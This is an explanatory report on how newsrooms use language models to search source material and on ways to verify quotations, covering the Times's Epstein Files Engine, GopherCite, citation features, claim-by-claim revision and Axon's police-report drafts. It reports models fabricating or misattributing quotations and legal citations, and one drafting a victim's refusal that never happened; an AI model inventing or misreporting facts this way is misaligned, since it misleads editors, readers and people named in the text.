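The New York Times's Epstein Files Engine is the most ambitious system with a published description. On 30 January 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of records on the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The Engine searches that release and earlier ones, the Times's archive, and a feed of headlines from other outlets. A language model turns a reporter's question into database queries for each collection, then writes a report with citations. A reporter could enter a person's name and learn what the files contained about them and which parts nobody had reported yet.

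Between 9 February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the Engine 4,500 questions, and its reports contributed to at least 20 published stories. Nguyen and colleagues told reporters to distrust any statistical claim, treat every report as fallible, verify findings against the documents, and do their own reporting. They argue that such agents serve newsrooms best as tools for exploring source material, not as autonomous writers. The Times's use of the Engine supports retrieval as an aid to reporters but offers little evidence about expansion, because people wrote the stories.

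Usage figures also can't show how often the answers were wrong. The Times did measure the accuracy of one component, Diff, which looks for repeated pages so that reporters see only new material. For pages with both text and a usable image, Diff calculates

score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

and flags a pair as duplicates if the score is at least 0.92. The two similarities must therefore average at least 0.88. One person labelled a sample of 400 pairs, and from this the researchers estimate that Diff caught 86% of real duplicates but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. It flagged about 630,000 pages, so roughly 450,000 of them weren't repeats.

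The example query in the paper leaves out flagged pages. Such a search could hide a new document because it used the same form as an old one. The researchers accept many false matches in order to remove repeats, and they note that some matches were themselves useful to reporters. But for a writer who needs one specific fact, a missing page is worse than a repeated one.

Dewey searches about 127,000 web articles and 200,000 digitised print articles that go back to 1978. Around 50 Inquirer staff took part in the pilot, including 15 to 20 reporters who used Dewey regularly. They told the developers that it could save several days on a request such as a summary of ten years' coverage, but that an easy factual question took as long as a Google search. In a case study published by the institute that runs the programme behind Dewey, Chivers acknowledges early hallucinations but gives no error rate.

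Other publishers have opened their archives to readers through chatbots, such as the Financial Times's Ask FT and The Washington Post's Ask The Post AI. In Indonesia, Tempo's chatbot may use only the publication's own articles, must link to them, and tells the reader when the archive lacks the information, according to JournalismAI's *From archive to knowledge assistant*. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that such newsroom chatbots carry labels warning that they are experimental and can make mistakes.

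Links to sources are useful only if someone follows them. In *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* (Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila, 2025), twelve journalists, most of them covering the war in Ukraine, described what they wanted from an automated tool and insisted on links to the original posts. The researchers built TeleFlash, which summarised more than 170 channels on the messaging app Telegram every morning and linked each point to its source. They invited over 30 journalists to try it, and 11 joined. None commented when asked for feedback, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone checked the links.

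None of these systems searches a reporter's own interviews and notes. Searching the Epstein files comes closest, because they are raw material rather than finished journalism, but the government had already made them public. Some newsrooms may have private tools they haven't described, and staff at the two news agencies in the WildChat study pasted interview transcripts into a chatbot on their own initiative. Proposals to give models the reporting record rest on the argument about missing information, and there are almost no published measurements of what a model does with a reporter's notes.

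### What a reporter can't hand over

Reporters have good reason to keep their notes out of such a system, because notes can name a source who was promised anonymity, and a commercial chatbot would send that name to another company's computers. Hagar and colleagues therefore designed their system to run entirely on a newsroom's own machine. It worked on a laptop with 24 GB of memory, but a typical run took two to three hours, and the models were far weaker than the best commercial ones.

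Even if the notes never leave the building, their contents can end up in the script. A model that has read a confidential interview may use a detail that could identify the source, such as what was said at a meeting of four people. Deleting names may not be enough to prevent this. One Times reporter used the Engine to try to identify the author of an anonymous document from its writing style, and the Engine found similar writing elsewhere in the files with the name visible. A reader with the right documents could try the same thing on an anonymous quotation.

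The first step of retrieval, dividing the transcript into passages, can separate off-the-record remarks from the statement that they are off the record. Suppose the head teacher, Joan Marsh, says "this next part is off the record" and then criticizes the council for ten minutes. A passage of 380 words covers about two and a half minutes of speech, so most of the passages from those ten minutes will contain her criticism but no sign that the reporter agreed not to publish it. To prevent this, someone has to label the whole stretch before the program divides the transcript, and each passage has to keep the label. The program can then exclude those passages from every search, much as Dewey filters by date and author.

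Unverified allegations are harder to label, because their status changes as the reporting goes on. Nguyen and colleagues write that many questions asked of the Engine concerned living people and unproven allegations, and that most leads did not pass the Times's verification. A model that wrote directly from the same files would have had access to all of those leads. It could repeat an accusation that reporters had looked into and dropped, and publishing that accusation might be defamatory even with an accurate link attached.

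Material that an editor rejected carries a similar risk even when nobody's reputation is at stake. A model that has only the brief and blames the flood for the cracked beam is guessing, and a check against the brief will catch the error. Once the model has the record, it can cite the parent who proposed the theory, so the same check finds a supporting passage and the error looks well sourced. The model also needs the engineer's rejection of the theory, but a search that ranks passages one at a time may return only the parent's statement.

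It may be most practical for the reporter to go through the notes first and give the model only what the outlet is willing to publish, with each doubt and rejected theory marked as such. If six of the 40 claims in the record are confidential, unverified or rejected, 34 remain and the gym script shrinks from 850 words to about 790. The reporter also has to reread a 40-minute interview to identify those six claims.

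## Checking quotations and leaving gaps visible

A model can misquote an interview even when the full transcript is in its prompt. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) had models draft education plans from ten interviews, then checked whether the quotations attributed to parents appeared in the transcripts. The check found 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations but only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's, or 59.4% when it ignored punctuation. The prompt asked for concerns in the parents' own words but didn't say to copy them exactly.

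### Copying instead of composing

The surest way to stop a model from composing quotations is to let it choose them but not write them. Software first divides the transcript into numbered passages and stores each one with its speaker. In the gym story, three of the passages might be:

| Passage | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Dana Price, engineer | "I wouldn't want my own kids under that beam till somebody's had it down." |
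| 15 | Dana Price, engineer | "Age is my best guess, but I can't tell you it was age till I've had a proper look." |
| 22 | Joan Marsh, head teacher | "We wrote to the council twice before anybody came to look at the roof." |

To quote Price on safety, the model writes a marker containing the number 14. The software looks up passage 14 and inserts the stored words, the quotation marks and Price's name. If no passage has that number, the software rejects the marker. It should also reject any quotation marks the model types itself, because otherwise the model could still invent a quotation.

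This method guarantees that a quotation matches the transcript, but the model could still choose the wrong passage, such as passage 15 for a sentence about safety. The software will also copy any mistakes in the transcript.

### Checking a quotation the model has written

Many tools let the model write the quotation and check it afterwards. A basic check has five steps:

1. Normalise working copies of the quotation and the transcript, by converting curly quotation marks to straight ones, removing extra spaces and ignoring capital letters.
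2. Search the transcript for the quotation as one unbroken string.
3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and search for each piece. The pieces must appear in the same order within one answer.
4. Compare the speaker named in the draft with the speaker in the transcript.
5. Have a person read the surrounding passage.

Here is the check applied to three quotations that a draft attributes to Price:

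| Quotation | Found in the transcript? | Actual speaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't want my own kids under that beam till somebody's had it down." | Yes, passage 14 | Price | Passes |
| "The gym must stay closed until builders repair the beam." | No | None | Step 2 catches the paraphrase |
| "We wrote to the council twice before anybody came to look at the roof." | Yes, passage 22 | Marsh | Step 4 catches the wrong speaker |

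A quotation can pass all the automatic checks and still mislead. Suppose the draft quotes Price as saying "It was age ... I've had a proper look." Both pieces appear in passage 15, in the right order and from the right speaker. Only someone who reads Price's whole answer will see that she said she couldn't yet be sure.

Normalising can also hide a change in meaning. If Price repeats a reporter's question in disbelief, "The flood did it?", a program that ignores question marks would accept a draft that quotes her as saying, "The flood did it."

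The ellipsis step matters because a plain search would class some honest quotations as fabricated. *GRACE* (2026), which introduces a set of questions about Canadian law, found that a model's citations often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. These quotations were legally valid, so the paper's program accepts a citation if every fragment occurs in the act.

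Some programs also look for an approximate match. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) tries an exact search first, then a normalised one, then looks for the most similar stretch of text. This last step is a good way to find the passage a model has misquoted, as long as the software then prints the stored words and not the model's version.

Confirming who said something is simple when a transcript labels its speakers, although speech recognition sometimes assigns one person's words to another. It is harder when the source is a finished article. In *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six models, all now old, identify the sources in 34 news stories. When the models found a sourced statement, they named the right source roughly 72% to 80% of the time.

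A string search is also more dependable than asking a model whether the quotation is there. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations whose page numbers had been changed to point to other pages in the same case. In about two-thirds of the cases where a model missed the error, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or otherwise directly supports the point. Models did this even when the passage contained a word-for-word quotation that wasn't on the cited page.

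### From GopherCite to current citation features

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that guaranteed exact quotations. GopherCite answers questions and follows each answer with a supporting quotation from a web page. After a short round of training, the largest model's quotations were exact about 75% of the time. To prevent the remaining errors, software limited the model's choice of tokens whenever it was quoting, so that it could only produce text from the page.

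Human raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. Exact quotation contributed little to these results. A version without the extra training scored only 21% on the explanation questions, even though software forced its quotations to be exact. Much of the improvement came from generating up to 64 answers per question and choosing the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human preferences.

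Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a current feature of its Claude models that copies text by reference. Software splits a document into sentences, the model outputs pointers to them, and the software fills in the cited text. In the example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude writes that the grass is green, the software attaches the first sentence, characters 0 to 20. Developers can also define their own blocks, so a newsroom could make each answer in an interview its own block.

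The programmer Matt Yeung had earlier described a similar pattern called Deterministic Quoting, which Willison considers a great idea but tricky to build. Anthropic's feature handles much of the implementation, but it attaches source passages to text that the model still writes freely, so a newsroom would still have to check any quotations in that text. In an earlier version of *Citations*, Anthropic guaranteed that every citation would point to a real passage. In the current version, it warns developers that a value extracted from a document may have no citation.

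There is little published evidence measuring the benefit. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Grounds Claude Outputs with New Seamless Citations Feature* reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, the feature increased "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with most custom-built systems. That figure is the company's own best case and doesn't measure how often the cited passages fully supported the claims.

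In *LAQuer*, the reader highlights a few words of the output to check, a model rewrites them as a statement that makes sense on its own, and the system finds the matching words in the source. For summaries, this cut the average amount of source text to read from 1,682 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the".

However, the shorter passages often left out something the reader needed. In a small check by the researchers, the full documents supported 91.5% of the facts in summaries, but the shorter passages supported only 39.0%. For long answers to questions, the figures were 90.9% and 59.5%. In one case, the system found the source's list of issues at a confirmation hearing but not the words showing that the hearing was for the Supreme Court.

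### When a genuine quotation doesn't support the claim

Suppose a script says that Price, who inspected the beam on Tuesday, thinks age cracked it, and it quotes passage 15 as support. The quotation is genuine and shows that she holds this opinion, but it doesn't mention Tuesday.

This is now the main weakness of capable models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program checked the wording, and another model judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. The researchers then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations. The table shows results for five of the models:

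| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 would score almost the same if only the wording of their quotations were checked, but GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported twice as many claims. Most of Opus 5's other quotations supported part of the claim. A further search of the guidelines usually found the missing evidence, so Opus 5 had often quoted too little rather than made something up.

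Zhang and colleagues warn that readers often treat a citation as proof, so a partly relevant quotation can falsely reassure them. A quotation can also fully support a false claim, for example when the page describes a fictional world. This is partly why GopherCite was no more truthful on a test of common misconceptions.

### Whether "add no new facts" works

General instructions, such as telling a model to add nothing, have a mixed record. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies backfired with most of them when they summarised research, but a more detailed instruction helped when models rewrote findings as news.

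Models can still fabricate answers when they are allowed to say they don't know. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi and European data protection law. The prompt told them to answer only from actual articles of the law and always let them reply that they were unsure or that no such article existed. Even so, 24% of the answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were fabricated. The test asked for article numbers rather than prose, so this rate doesn't apply to news writing.

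Instructions seem to work better when they ask for something specific. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to copy word for word, it attached an exact quotation to 98.3% of its claims, whereas fewer than half its quotations from the parents were exact. The tasks, languages and methods of checking differed, so the instruction may explain only part of the gap. Adding it takes almost no effort, but a program still has to check the quotations.

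### Revising the draft claim by claim

The claim-by-claim procedure that researchers use to score a text can also repair it:

1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Search the source for passages that support each claim.
3. Keep a claim if the passages support all of it, and link it to them.
4. If they support only part of it, cut the rest.
5. If they support none of it, delete the claim or mark a gap.
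6. Check the new version, because rewriting can introduce new claims.

If the script has "Price, who has inspected school roofs for 20 years, says age cracked the beam", the revised sentence would be "Price's best guess is that age cracked the beam", which removes the 20 years and restores her doubt.

The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest how much each step might achieve. The original quotations fully supported 244 of its 658 claims, and the further search found support for another 316, leaving 98 for someone to cut or correct. But the researchers had based their questions on the guidelines, so most of the evidence was available. The 900-word gym script would lose about half its length, because half its claims had no legitimate source.

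*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes a method that regenerates unsupported claims until citations back every sentence. A model that must write more than its source contains also needs a way to stop when it finds no supporting citation. Otherwise it may keep rewriting until it finds a passage that only sounds relevant.

Strict checking can also remove good material. "Price said she wouldn't let her own children under the beam" is a fair paraphrase but would fail an exact search, so the program should search only for words in quotation marks. Even then, it would reject a translated quotation, or one where a reporter had cut an "um", unless the newsroom allowed for such changes.

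A newsroom could avoid paraphrase by publishing only copied passages, but choosing the right ones is difficult. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions using only text copied from research papers. They compared its selections with those of human experts, with a score of 100 meaning that both chose exactly the same words. The best model scored 53.6. The experts' task was hard too, since in one case they kept only one 92-character sentence from a passage of 4,700 characters. A podcast made this way would also lack transitions and explanations connecting the quotations.

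### Showing what is missing

After the unsupported claims are gone, the draft may have holes in it. If the brief says that the gym will reopen in the third week of April but not on which day, a model has at least four honest options:

| Method | What the model writes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | "The gym will reopen in the third week of April." | The editor may not notice that the day is missing |
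| Placeholder | "The gym will reopen on [INSERT day] in the third week of April." | Someone has to find the day or rewrite the sentence |
| Question to the user | "Which day will the gym reopen?" | The user may not know, and the draft has to wait |
| Abstention | "The brief doesn't say which day the gym will reopen." | Listeners will tolerate only a few such statements |

GopherCite replied "I don't know" when its reward model gave an answer a low score. By declining about 30% of the questions, it raised the share of good answers among those it gave from 80% to 90% for factual questions and from 67% to 80% for explanations. Out of 100 factual questions, that means about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones instead of 80 and 20, so the system avoided 13 bad answers but lost 17 good ones. This trade could be sensible for quotations, where one invention can do serious harm, but a poor one for harmless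 background.

#### Placeholders in police reports

American police forces have tried placeholders on a large scale. Draft One, made by Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model writes an INSERT statement wherever it needs information that isn't in the transcript. The officer has to edit each one before continuing, then sign the report.

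The sample in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* concerns a driver stopped for speeding near a school. It has seven placeholders, including "[INSERT method of speed determination]", because the officer never said aloud how they had measured the speed. Leaving a placeholder is much better than guessing that the officer used a radar gun. But a placeholder can also suggest a fact. One in the sample is for any safety advice given to the driver, and a hurried officer might fill it with advice that nobody gave.

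Axon's study found that outside experts rated reports written with Draft One higher for terminology and coherence, and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. They didn't rate accuracy. In a later independent study, described by the ACLU, 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing which 20 had involved Draft One. They rated those 20 significantly lower for accuracy. These ratings reflect how accurate the reports seemed. Both studies tested the whole product, so neither shows whether the placeholders helped.

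A model can insert a placeholder only where it detects a gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes tests of AI technology at Carnegie Mellon University. In one assault case, the input recorded that the victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI-generated report stated that the victim had refused to go. It should have had a placeholder for the missing reason, but nothing distinguished the invented refusal from the rest of the text.

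Human review doesn't reliably catch such errors. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced officers to correct reports containing deliberate mistakes, the officers missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI-generated text, and the setting was artificial. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, found that errors in such reports can also distort people's memory of an incident, and that actively reviewing the report only partly protected against this. A reporter who checks a draft against memory instead of the recording may face the same problem.

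Checking and filling gaps also takes time. Kulkarni and colleagues, most of whom worked for Axon, report that officers claimed to save about 22 minutes per report. But in a randomised trial with 85 participants at one police department, Adams, Barter and colleagues (*No man's hand*, 2024) found no improvement in writing speed. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, didn't find that Draft One saved time either. According to the EFF, the Anchorage deputy chief pointed out that officers have to add details themselves "if they saw something but didn't say it", because the audio leaves those details out.

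An officer can also delete a placeholder without supplying the missing fact. The EFF found that Draft One doesn't keep its first draft, so nobody can later tell which gaps the officer filled, which they deleted, or who wrote a disputed sentence. A newsroom that uses placeholders could save the original draft and have its publishing software block any article that still contains a placeholder.
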